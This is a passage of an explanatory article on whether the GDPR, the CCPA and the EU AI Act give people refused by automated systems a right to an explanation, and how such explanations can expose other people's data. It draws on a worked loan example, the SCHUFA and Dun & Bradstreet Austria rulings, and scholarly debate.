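# Explaining automated decisions under the GDPR and CCPA without exposing other people's data

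## Which rights to an explanation does the GDPR give, and where does it protect other people?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, which means any information about a person who can be identified. It has applied since May 2018. The data subject is the person the data is about, and the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Each EU country has a supervisory authority, a public body that handles complaints and can order controllers to comply. A few of the GDPR's rules deal with automated decisions, and under them someone whom a computer has turned down can ask how the decision was made. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) now has rules with a similar aim.

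Suppose a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website, is refused within seconds and asks the bank why. The decision came from a program trained on earlier customers' records to tell good borrowers from bad ones. A full answer, or proof that the answer is true, may therefore require some of those customers' data, which the GDPR also protects.

### What the applicant can ask for

When a bank collects data from an applicant, for instance through the application form, Article 13(2)(f) requires it to tell her, without her having to ask, that it uses automated decision-making. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences for her. Article 14(2)(g) puts the same duty on a controller that got her data from somewhere else, such as a credit agency, and that controller normally has a month to comply. Because this notice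 goes out before the program has decided anything about her, it can only describe the system in general. It is often a passage in a privacy policy that is the same for every applicant, and it need not contain anybody's records.

After the refusal she can make an access request under Article 15. The bank must then confirm whether it uses data about her, let her see that data and give her the further information that the article lists. One item on that list, Article 15(1)(h), repeats the phrase about "meaningful information" from Articles 13 and 14 word for word, but she is now asking about a decision that the bank has already made. Under Article 12, the answer must be concise, intelligible and in plain language, must normally come within a month, and must be free unless the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

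Article 15(3) entitles her to a copy of the personal data that the bank is using. The copy contains facts about her, such as her income as the bank recorded it, her payment history and any score that the bank has calculated for her. She can use it to spot a wrong figure, but it does not explain why the program refused her.

Article 22(1) gives her a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the EU, the highest court on EU law, reads this as a general ban that applies whether or not she objects. Article 22(2) allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises them, or if she has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or her consent, Article 22(3) requires it at least to let her obtain human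 intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must include its own safeguards. Article 22 does not contain the word "explanation".

### The passages that protect other people

The most direct protection is Article 15(4), under which the right to a copy "shall not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". A bank can rely on it to black out a guarantor's bank details in an applicant's file. But on its wording, Article 15(4) covers only the copy under Article 15(3), not the information about the logic of the decision, so a bank that leaves something out of an explanation to protect other customers cannot simply rely on it. A court in Vienna found this unclear and asked the Court of Justice whether Article 15(4) limits the explanation at all.

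Under Recital 63, the right of access as a whole, not just the right to a copy, should not harm the rights and freedoms of others, including trade secrets and software copyright. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that give the reasons for it. They are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 63 also states that the result "should not be a refusal to provide all information to the data subject". A bank that refuses to tell a customer anything because its model contains other people's data therefore goes against the recital, even though the recital supports its concern about that data.

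Article 23(1)(i) allows the EU or a member state to pass a law that narrows the rights in Articles 12 to 22 to protect "the rights and freedoms of others". Such a law must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Under Article 23(2), it must also contain, where relevant, specific provisions on matters such as the categories of data, the scope of the restriction, safeguards against abuse, and the right of the people affected to be told about the restriction. A bank cannot rely on Article 23 directly, only on a law that meets these conditions.

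The GDPR's ordinary rules also apply. Sending the applicant another customer's record is itself a use of that customer's data, so the bank needs a legal basis for it under Article 6. None of the texts gives priority to either the applicant or the other customers. Under Recital 4, data protection is not an absolute right and must be weighed proportionately against other fundamental rights, which leaves the weighing to whoever decides each case.

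### Which decisions count

An applicant who is refused can count on an explanation only if the decision was solely automated and had a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 15(1)(h) refers to such decisions, which are defined in Article 22, but adds "at least in those cases", so the right may extend to others. Recital 71 gives two examples of solely automated decisions: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement.

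Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". In guidelines revised in 2018, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national supervisory authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board, said that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the result and really considers the case. Article 22 still applies if an employee routinely passes on what the software produces.

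Credit scores posed a harder problem, because the company that calculates the score is often not the one that refuses the loan. SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency, gives lenders a probability that a person will meet their payments. After receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a lender turned down an applicant, known in the court papers as OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

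The Court of Justice rejected that argument in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection, in which the lender would owe an explanation it could not give because it did not know how the score was calculated, while the agency that did know would owe nothing. It is less certain how strongly a lender must rely on the score for the rule to apply. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. A lender that gives the score modest weight among other factors relies on it much less.

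The case also matters here because other people's payment histories are part of the reason for such a score, whether or not the explanation mentions them. The agency places a person in a group of people with comparable characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did.

### The dispute over whether the right existed

From 2016 to 2024, scholars disagreed about whether these provisions together gave people a right to have a particular decision explained. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman framed the debate in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), arguing that the GDPR would in effect create such a right and that it would be hard to satisfy with complex machine-learning models.

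In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR requires an explanation of how a system works in general, but not of why it reached a particular result. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, which is not legally binding, but not in the binding list of safeguards in Article 22(3). They considered the omission deliberate because the European Parliament's draft had included an explanation among the safeguards. They also argued that Article 13 could not require reasons for a particular decision, since the notice comes before the decision, and that Article 15 does not require them either, since it uses the same words. They concluded that the GDPR contained a more limited "right to be informed".

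In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, meaning that she can use it to exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. The argument against a right to explanation relied on a distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, which they also disputed. If a model always gives the same output for the same input, someone who understands how it works and knows her own data can see why it produced her result, so a real explanation of the system provides most of an explanation of the decision.

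In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale focused more on whether the right to an explanation was useful than on whether it existed. They doubted that the explanations computer scientists could produce would match what the law required, and they warned against relying on individuals to police algorithms, since most lack the time and expertise. They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as the duty to assess the impact of risky data use in advance.

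The argument from the drafting history still has force for Articles 13 and 14, since a notice cannot give reasons for a decision that nobody has made yet. It was weaker for Article 15, under which a person can ask after the decision. The Court of Justice settled the question on 27 February 2025, when it held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Much like Selbst and Powles, it reasoned that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it under Article 22(3). The court also relied on Recital 71, which had seemed too weak to establish the right on its own.

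### What the GDPR contains on discrimination

The GDPR offers limited help to an applicant who suspects that a bank rejected her because of her origin or sex. The clearest passage is again in Recital 71, which says that controllers should use suitable mathematical or statistical procedures, correct the causes of inaccuracies, and prevent discriminatory effects based on racial or ethnic origin, political opinion, religion or beliefs, trade union membership, genetic or health status, or sexual orientation. This passage addresses outcomes, but recitals are not legally binding.

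The binding rules restrict which data may be used. Article 9(1) prohibits, with exceptions, the use of "special categories" of data, which are roughly the traits in Recital 71 plus biometric data used to identify someone and data about a person's sex life. Article 22(4) forbids automated decisions based on such data unless the person has given explicit consent or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards must be in place in either case. The Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly, to include data from which someone could indirectly infer one of these traits.

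Sex and age are not on either list, but they are the sort of data that goes into a credit score. In the Vienna case, the court-appointed expert named date of birth, address and sex among the data behind the applicant's score. Other EU laws prohibit discrimination on these grounds in many settings, but the GDPR does not require the bank to prove to her that it has obeyed them. Article 15 gives a person access only to data "concerning him or her", so she cannot use it to find out whether men with her income got the loan.

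### The Digital Omnibus: changes that are not yet law

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would change several of these articles. Its GDPR changes had not become law by December 2026, so the provisions described above still apply. The proposed changes to Articles 12 and 22 are the ones relevant to explanations.

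Article 12(5) currently lets a controller charge for or refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Commission wanted to extend this to access requests in which the person "abuses the rights conferred by this regulation" (quoted in an analysis on the legal site Mondaq) for a purpose other than protecting their own data. The controller would still have to demonstrate the abuse, though an accompanying recital would lower the standard to a "reasonable level". EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups that opposes the proposal, objected that controllers could refuse, delay or charge for requests merely by claiming abuse. If the refused loan applicant wanted the information for a discrimination claim, for example, the bank could argue that her purpose was something other than protecting her data.

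The EU's data protection authorities asked for a narrower test in a joint opinion. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, moved in that direction. Its draft of 21 May, the *Digital Omnibus* (2026) compromise text, refers to an "abusive intention" that the controller can demonstrate. Examples include making a request in the hope of a refusal so as to demand compensation, and offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. Repeated requests are not automatically excessive under this draft. It does not amend Article 15 itself, so any effect on the right to an explanation would come through the grounds for refusing requests.

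The Commission proposed to change Article 22 from a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It also proposed that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. Under the stricter 2018 guidelines, a controller could not claim necessity if it had an effective and less intrusive alternative. EDRi feared that automation would become the default in credit and employment, with human review reduced to a formality.

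The member states' position on the change to Article 22 shifted. In March 2026 EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed a first compromise text that left the change out. The May draft revised the article again. It returned to a right not to be subject to automated decisions and preserved human intervention and the right to contest, but its recital 38 kept the Commission's idea that a controller may automate a decision even when a human could make it. It added that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the less intrusive one. The change would affect the applicant's right to an explanation less than it would affect the chance that a machine decides her case.

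The Council of the EU announced its agreed negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. This also affects other people's data, because a narrower definition would have put some records with the names removed entirely outside the GDPR.

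Talks between the Council and the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has a position of its own. In June, a joint draft from its civil liberties and industry committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported in October that Parliament expected to agree in February, which now looks optimistic. On 7 December, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of a split inside its largest group, the centre-right EPP.

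### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a separate right to an explanation. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act, such as a system for assessing creditworthiness or for recruitment. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

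Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to decisions that are not solely automated. If a loan officer considers the score and refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, but Article 86 can still apply. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the right, as the GDPR does for solely automated decisions. Article 86 has no equivalent of Article 15(4) of the GDPR, but other people's data is still protected because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules on it in force.

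The starting date is not entirely clear. Article 86 falls under the AI Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. But in 2025 the Commission proposed, in a companion to the Digital Omnibus, to postpone the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, according to the law firm Schoenherr. The member states' ambassadors approved a provisional deal on that package on 13 May 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) gave June as the date for Parliament's vote, with formal adoption by the Council to follow. The Commission's text postponed the sections that define and regulate high-risk systems, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. If the final law follows that text, the right has formally applied since August 2026, but the definition it depends on has not. An applicant who invokes Article 86 before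 December 2027 can expect the bank to reply that its system does not yet count as high-risk.

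## Why might explaining one person's decision require other people's data?

Whichever law a refused applicant relies on, the lender has to explain a decision that its program based on other people's histories. A small example shows how much one person's result can depend on other people's data.

### A lender with eight past borrowers

Anna earns €31,000 a year and applies for a loan. The lender has records of eight past borrowers, and its program looks up the five whose incomes are nearest to hers. It approves the loan if at least three of those five repaid. Statisticians call this a nearest-neighbour model. The eight records are its training data, the past cases it uses to make decisions.

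| Income (thousands of euros) | What happened | Distance from Anna's income | Among her nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | defaulted | 7 | no |
| 27 | defaulted | 4 | yes |
| 29 | repaid | 2 | yes |
| 30 | defaulted | 1 | yes |
| 33 | defaulted | 2 | yes |
| 34 | repaid | 3 | yes |
| 37 | repaid | 6 | no |
| 40 | repaid | 9 | no |

The program refuses Anna because only two of the five borrowers nearest to her repaid, those earning 29 and 34. If any one of the three defaulters had been missing from the records, the borrower earning 37, who repaid, would have taken that place and Anna would have got the loan, even though her own data would have been the same.

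The lender's fullest explanation of the refusal lists the five borrowers with their incomes and shows which of them failed to pay. Computer scientists call this an example-based explanation. It shows Anna exactly how the program reached its result, but it also reveals five people's finances to her. Leaving out the names may not protect them much if she lives in a small town and knows who else borrowed from the same lender.

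A counterfactual explanation states how Anna's own data would have had to differ for the decision to change. She needed to earn just over €32,000. Above €32,000, the borrower earning €37,000 is nearer to her than the one earning €27,000 and replaces that borrower in the group, which brings the number who repaid to three. The explanation mentions only Anna, but it still contains some information about other people. The €32,000 figure is the midpoint between €27,000 and €37,000, so someone who knew the rule and one of those incomes might work out the other. Researchers have measured leaks of this sort in explanations of real models.

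Few lenders decide in quite this way. A bank is more likely to use a formula or a neural network, which takes in the records during training and reduces them to numbers called weights. After that, the bank can run the model without the records. Anna's lender turns down everyone who earns less than €32,000 and approves everyone who earns more, so it too could delete its eight records, keep only the threshold and go on making the same decisions. Her refusal would still depend on the eight borrowers, but nobody could tell that from the threshold. Much of the disagreement about explanations comes from this difference between what a model does, which anyone with access can find out by running it, and why it came to do that.

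### Four ways in which other people come in

Training records are only one of the ways in which an explanation can involve other people.

Other people's results can help a person check a decision. If Anna suspects that the lender treats women worse than men, she can learn very little from her own refusal. She would want to know what happened to men who earn €31,000. Those men may have applied last week and may not appear in the training data, so even if the lender perfectly protected its past borrowers' data, it would still have to decide what to tell Anna about those applicants.

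Some data is about two people. *Show Us the Data* (Grant and Wischik, 2020) describes a dispute between Uber and four of its drivers, who threatened legal action under Article 15 of the GDPR. Uber suspends drivers whose average rating falls too low. The drivers could not see which trips had lowered their averages, so they asked for the rating each passenger had given. Each rating describes the driver's work, but it is also one passenger's opinion of a trip that the driver may well remember.

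Other decisions rank people against each other. Suppose an employer has one job to fill and a program gives the three applicants scores of 82, 79 and 74. The applicant with 79 was rejected because another applicant scored 82, and no fact about her alone explains that. Even a counterfactual explanation would reveal the winner's score, since it would tell her that she needed more than 82. Anna's case is different because the lender can approve her without turning down anyone else.

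Removing names from the training data might protect past borrowers, but it would not protect the passenger who gave the rating or the applicant who came first.

### The argument that the law cannot have both

Thomas Grant, a specialist in international law at Cambridge, and Damon Wischik, a computer scientist there, argue that the right to privacy and the right to an explanation fundamentally conflict, and that lawsuits will expose the conflict. Their argument is mainly about training data.

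The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful" information, and Grant and Wischik argue that information nobody can use is not meaningful. Some people want an explanation to help them decide what to do next. Grant and Wischik imagine a woman whom an algorithm has denied a licence to run a fish and chip shop, for reasons outside her control. If she learned that the decision was practically random, with a 25% chance of approval, she could simply apply again. If the chance was 0.001%, she would know not to bother.

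Other people want to challenge the decision. It may contain a mistake, such as a mistyped figure, or rest on an unlawful ground, such as sex. Or the program may be lawful but work badly, like a mortgage program that ignores the size of the loan. Someone who has received only a refusal usually does not know which of these problems applies, if any, so her first step is to demand enough information to find out. Campaign groups that distrust a system can also support individual claimants, as Worker Info Exchange did for the Uber drivers.

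In an ordinary program, a line of code that denies licences to women would be easy to spot. By contrast, a machine-learning system's code mostly describes how to learn, and what the system has learned is stored in its weights, which may number in the millions. Grant and Wischik think reading those weights to find sexism is about as promising as inspecting the wiring of someone's brain for it. In their example, which resembles Anna's case, a company plots past customers' incomes against the profit it made from each, fits a curve through the points, and uses the curve to predict the profit from a new customer. Telling her the curve's parameters would explain nothing. Grant and Wischik think the sensible explanation is that past customers with similar incomes brought in about that much, and that a complete one might include those customers' cases. They do not think a list of the most similar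 records is enough, because somebody still has to decide what counts as similar and how well the curve fits.

A company that explains its decisions to customers largely sets its own standard, and a customer who trusts it may accept a general account. If she sues, the company no longer decides what is good enough. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR do not explicitly require an explanation to be true, but a duty to explain would be absurd if a false explanation satisfied it. The claimant can therefore ask for proof. Grant and Wischik hold that nobody can judge whether an explanation of a machine-learning result is accurate without seeing the data behind the result. If the company offers a summary of its data, the claimant's lawyer will suggest that the company chose the data to suit its case and ask for more, until only the records themselves are left to give.

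Removing names from those records does not satisfy the claimant either. The records may still identify people. In 2007 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a little about a Netflix subscriber could find that person's record in a set of film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Even perfect anonymisation would hide part of the data, which could include whatever the claimant says made the decision unlawful.

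Grant and Wischik compare withholding training data to using an anonymous jury. American judges sometimes keep jurors' names and addresses from the parties, particularly in terrorism and organised crime cases. A defendant who does not know who the jurors are cannot find out whether they are prejudiced, so the right to object to a juror loses much of its value. They argue that a claimant who cannot see the data that trained the machine likewise cannot tell whether it was biased.

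The comparison is only partly convincing. A juror's name matters because the defence can use it to learn things about the juror that the courtroom does not reveal. Anna can see that the default of the borrower earning 33 counted against her without knowing the borrower's name. She would need the name only to ask the borrower whether the record was right. Anonymisation does more damage when it removes or blurs traits such as sex or ethnic origin, because discrimination claims are about those traits. American courts have also managed to work with anonymous juries. The practice seems to have begun in a federal trial in New York in 1977 and had reached state courts by the 1990s, although some state appeal courts have since reversed verdicts because the jury was anonymous.

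### What companies can say in their defence

Grant and Wischik expect companies to raise five defences and think that each will probably fail.

A company may say that it owed no explanation because a human made the decision. Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, this defence works only if the human considered all the relevant data. If the employee saw the program's output, the claimant will argue that the relevant data includes the program's training data. A company could avoid this by having someone decide the case again without seeing the output, but it would need a second set of staff. The claimant might then complain that one person with a few documents makes cruder decisions than a program trained on a million cases. This reply is weaker than the others, because a person who decides without the program can state reasons without mentioning anyone else's record, so a company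 that can afford such staff may have a complete defence.

A company may also say that it has described how its system works in general. Grant and Wischik answer that Recital 71 refers to an explanation of the decision reached, which a description of the system's design does not provide. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since strengthened that answer. Or the company may say that it followed the regulator's guidance, but guidance does not bind the courts, and Grant and Wischik point out that the UK's Information Commissioner avoids promising that any particular set of steps is enough.

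The company's remaining defences are that it has already explained the decision, and that explaining further would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. Grant and Wischik answer the first by repeating that a court cannot test the explanation without the data. On effort, they say that an explanation is either valid or not, so a true explanation has no "proportionate" version. The GDPR's wording on disproportionate effort does not fit well here anyway, because it applies to the notices that companies send under Article 14, and Article 15 has no such exception. But Grant and Wischik's reply on effort confuses whether an explanation is true, which may not be a matter of degree, with how much evidence a court asks for and who gets to see it, both of which can vary.

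### Guidance without anyone else's records

Grant and Wischik's argument that explanations require other people's data does not hold in every case. They accept that someone who wants guidance only needs to know the shape of the fitted curve, meaning what the program would decide if she did one thing or another. They mention counterfactual explanations as one way to tell her.

The best-known case for such explanations is *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Wachter and Mittelstadt had disputed the right to an explanation earlier that year, but with Russell they proposed that companies should explain both favourable and unfavourable decisions anyway, in a form that avoids the usual difficulties. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earns £30,000 and that it would have offered her one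 at £45,000. Without knowing how the model works internally, she can understand the decision, contest it if her recorded income is wrong, and judge whether a pay rise would make it worth applying again.

To find a counterfactual, a computer holds the model fixed and searches for an altered version of the applicant, *x′*, that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

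Here *f(x′)* is the model's score for the altered applicant, *y′* is the score she wants, and *d* measures how far the altered version is from the real one, *x*. The computer raises the number λ until the score is close enough to the target. For *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs. The typical variation is calculated from a whole dataset, so the method does use other people's data, but only as one summary figure per input.

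They tried the method on a dataset of American law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and law school entrance exam scores. They then calculated which changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. Three needed only a different exam score. The other two, whom the dataset recorded as black, needed a different exam score and to be recorded as white. The explanations revealed the network's use of race without showing anyone another student's record.

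Grant and Wischik doubt that counterfactuals help when the complaint is about an unlawful ground. The law school result suggests that this is too pessimistic if a model uses a trait such as race directly. Their doubt is better founded when a counterfactual leaves race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that this is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things on which the decision depends. They also say that counterfactuals do not supply the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias.

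Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals are less likely to infringe the rights of others under Article 15(4) and Recital 63, because a company need not disclose anyone else's data. The explanation itself does not state that data, but someone could sometimes infer it, as the midpoint in Anna's case shows. A counterfactual may also involve a change the person cannot make, so they recommend giving several. It is useful as advice only while the company keeps the same model, and they suggest that a company could promise to honour it for a set period.

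### Checking an explanation by running the model

An expert can test some explanations without the training data, so the central claim that nobody can is too strong. Suppose Anna's lender tells her that it refuses people at €31,000 and approves them just above €32,000. An expert with access to the program can enter €31,000, €31,900 and €32,100. If the results match the explanation, the expert has confirmed that it is true of that program without seeing any borrower's record.

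The records alone would not be enough to explain Anna's refusal. If the lender's rule used the three nearest borrowers instead of five and required two of them to have repaid, the same eight records would still lead to a refusal for Anna. But that rule would also refuse an applicant earning €33,000, whom the actual rule approves. To know which explanation is true, someone has to know the rule or run the program.

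Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, start from much the same courtroom picture as Grant and Wischik. A bank and a customer it has refused have opposing interests, so the bank has no incentive to explain its model in a way that helps her contest the decision. The paper criticizes post-hoc explanations, which a separate algorithm produces after the decision by querying the model. These include counterfactuals, as well as feature attributions, which give each input a number for its influence on the result. Bordt and colleagues argue that such methods leave so much room for choice that a bank can pick whichever explanation suits it without anyone noticing.

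Wachter and colleagues illustrate how much an explanation can depend on choices made in producing it. They drew a score that depends on a single input and approximated it around one point with a straight line, as some attribution methods do. The line sloped upwards with one choice of range and downwards with another. A bank could therefore tell a customer that a higher value helps her or that it hurts her, and either statement would come from applying the method faithfully. Rerunning the model would not show that the bank had picked the more convenient explanation.

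That is a weakness in the reply to Grant and Wischik, but the training data is not the remedy. Bordt and colleagues conclude that testing an explanation can at best show that it is consistent with the decision, and that examiners usually do better to test the decisions directly. For that they need the model and a range of applicants to run through it. The applicants can be invented, although real ones better show how the model treats the people who actually apply. Anna cannot run these tests because the lender has the program, but a court's expert or a supervisory authority could.

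### The GDPR's own way of dealing with the conflict

The choice between privacy and explainability also looks less stark in the legal texts. The GDPR calls for weighing both sides' rights, which can lead to a partial answer. Grant and Wischik themselves mention a similar conflict that the Court of Justice settled in *Commission v Bavarian Lager* (2010). A beer company asked for the minutes of a meeting about its own complaint, the European Commission withheld the names of people who had attended, and the Court sided with the Commission. The Court has since dealt with other people's data in explanations, in the Vienna credit-score dispute.

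How far a claimant can press for more data also depends on court procedure. Grant and Wischik acknowledge that the picture of a lawyer who keeps asking for more fits best in common-law countries such as the United Kingdom and Ireland, where each party gathers its own evidence and challenges the other side's. In most EU countries the judge has a larger role and can appoint an expert, as the court in Vienna did. Grant and Wischik respond that these systems are more adversarial in practice than people suppose. That may be so, but a judge who can send an expert to look at the records has less reason to order the company to give them to the claimant. They also concede that even a common-law judge cuts off questions that go too far, but they don't expect that to happen here because they regard the training data as plainly relevant.

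### When the records are still necessary

Two problems remain after these objections.

The checks described so far assume that the expert runs the same program that refused Anna. Suppose the lender's real program also marks people down for living in certain districts, and the lender gives the expert a simpler version that looks only at income. Both versions refuse Anna at €31,000, so the expert cannot tell from her case which one the lender used. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, prove more generally that a single explanation cannot reveal such a switch, so detecting it requires repeated queries or some form of cryptographic proof.

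Good record-keeping would solve much of this. Companies replace their models regularly, so Wachter and colleagues say that a company must either compute the counterfactual when it makes the decision or keep a log of the model as it stood at that time. A dated copy that the lender cannot alter afterwards would let an expert run the right program, and it need not contain anyone's records unless the program, like a nearest-neighbour model, runs on them directly. Without such a copy, the expert has to check the program in ways that involve reading other people's data. One way is to see whether the program reproduces the decisions that the lender sent to other applicants in the same month, since a version without the districts would get some of them wrong. Another is to train the program again from the original records and compare the two, though training often involves some randomness, so they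 may not match exactly.

The second problem is finding out why a model learned a bad pattern. Suppose the borrower earning 33 repaid, but an employee recorded a default by mistake. With the correct entry, three of Anna's nearest five would have repaid and she would have got the loan. Running the program would not reveal the mistake, because the program is working correctly on a wrong record. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, so Anna cannot use it to correct a stranger's entry, and the stranger may not know the entry exists.

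Explaining apparent discrimination can also require other people's data. An expert who runs a model may find that it scores women lower than men with the same income. This might be because the lender once charged women higher interest, so more of them defaulted, or because it recorded their late payments more strictly, or because the records contain too few women to support any pattern. The model could behave the same way in each case, but the remedy would differ. Here Grant and Wischik are right that explaining why the model's curve has a certain value at a certain point leads back to the people whose data shaped it.

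Anna does not necessarily have to see those people's data herself. Grant and Wischik consider letting a judge or expert examine it in private and call this perhaps more promising than anonymisation, but they object that the people in the records may not have agreed to it. Whoever checks the data will probably need more than the table of eight incomes. The mistake about the borrower earning 33 does not show up in a column that says "defaulted", so the checker would have to look at the payments on that borrower's account to find it.

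## What did the EU Court of Justice decide about other people's data in an explanation?

In case C-203/22, decided in 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that a company which believes an explanation contains other people's records must hand those records to a supervisory authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person asking may see. The case began with a phone contract and raised the question of who may see other people's records when someone needs them to check an explanation.

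### A refusal over €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Bisnode Austria, now Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to the Federal Administrative Court and argued that a trade secret protected everything it had not yet told her. By then it had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court ruled that the agency owed CK either a proper explanation or adequate reasons for not giving one. That ruling became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna,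 which enforces such rulings, to act. The city refused because it thought the agency had already done enough, so she went to Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien.

The agency's information also contradicted the refusal. CK had received a score indicating very good credit, yet the operator had turned her down as unlikely to be able to pay €10 a month. In its request for a CJEU ruling, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022) considered it highly probable that the information was false. Like Grant and Wischik, it reasoned that a false answer could not satisfy the duty to explain.

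### The expert's list

Under Austrian law, an enforcement order must state exactly what a company has to do, and the court can add a daily penalty until the company does it. "Meaningful information" is not that exact, so the Vienna court appointed a university professor to spell out what the agency owed CK. The professor listed four items:

- the personal data about CK that the agency had turned into factors, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
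- the mathematical formula that produced her score from those factors;
- the value that the agency had given her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert wanted the agency to state the neighbouring intervals and their values as well, because they would show how close she was to a different result. For example, if an agency gives everyone aged 30 to 39 the same value and a higher value from age 40, a woman of 39 learns that her score will improve when she turns 40.

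With these four items CK could have recalculated her own score, but a single score could not show that the agency had used that formula. The expert therefore added a list of other people's scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The list had to cover at least 100 people, if necessary by going beyond the twelve months. For each score, the agency had to state who had ordered it, when the agency had supplied it and to whom. The agency would then document all 100 cases in the same detail as CK's, or ask the court to pick a smaller sample of at least 25. It would have to explain every score that the formula did not reproduce. If doubts remained, an expert would get access to the agency's computer systems.

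To run the formula on these cases, CK would have needed each customer's date of birth, address and sex. The Vienna court understood the expert to require cases that were not anonymised. Details of who had ordered each score were included so that someone could check that the cases were genuine, but CK would also have learned from them which companies these customers had tried to do business with.

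### The questions from Vienna

The Verwaltungsgericht Wien regarded this conflict as typical of profiling, the automated assessment of people's characteristics or likely behaviour. It sent the CJEU six questions in February 2022. The CJEU paused the case until it had decided the SCHUFA case on credit scores. The Vienna court then kept its questions because that judgment had not answered them.

In question 3(a), the Vienna court asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can find out whether it is true. In question 3(b), it asked whether, if so, and if CK could check the information only with the help of other people's data, the agency could show that data to the authority or court alone, which would do the checking itself. The Vienna court called this arrangement a "black box". It had taken the idea from Article 9 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which allows courts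 to limit who sees a secret during a lawsuit. However, that article always gives access to at least one person from each side and their lawyers, while the black box would have excluded CK.

In Question 3(c), the Vienna court asked which rights CK would keep if the other people's data were withheld, and whether she must at least receive it in pseudonymised form, with the names removed. The court was uneasy about its own suggestion because keeping the data from her could make it impossible to contest the decision. It thought that Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy and a fair trial, permitted this only within very narrow limits. A list without names would have let CK recalculate the scores, but she could hardly have checked that the customers existed. If the list included birth dates and addresses, she might still have recognised a neighbour.

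In Question 5, the Vienna court asked whether Article 15(4) of the GDPR limits explanations as well as copies of personal data. It thought the provision's purpose might extend beyond its wording.

### What the agency has to explain

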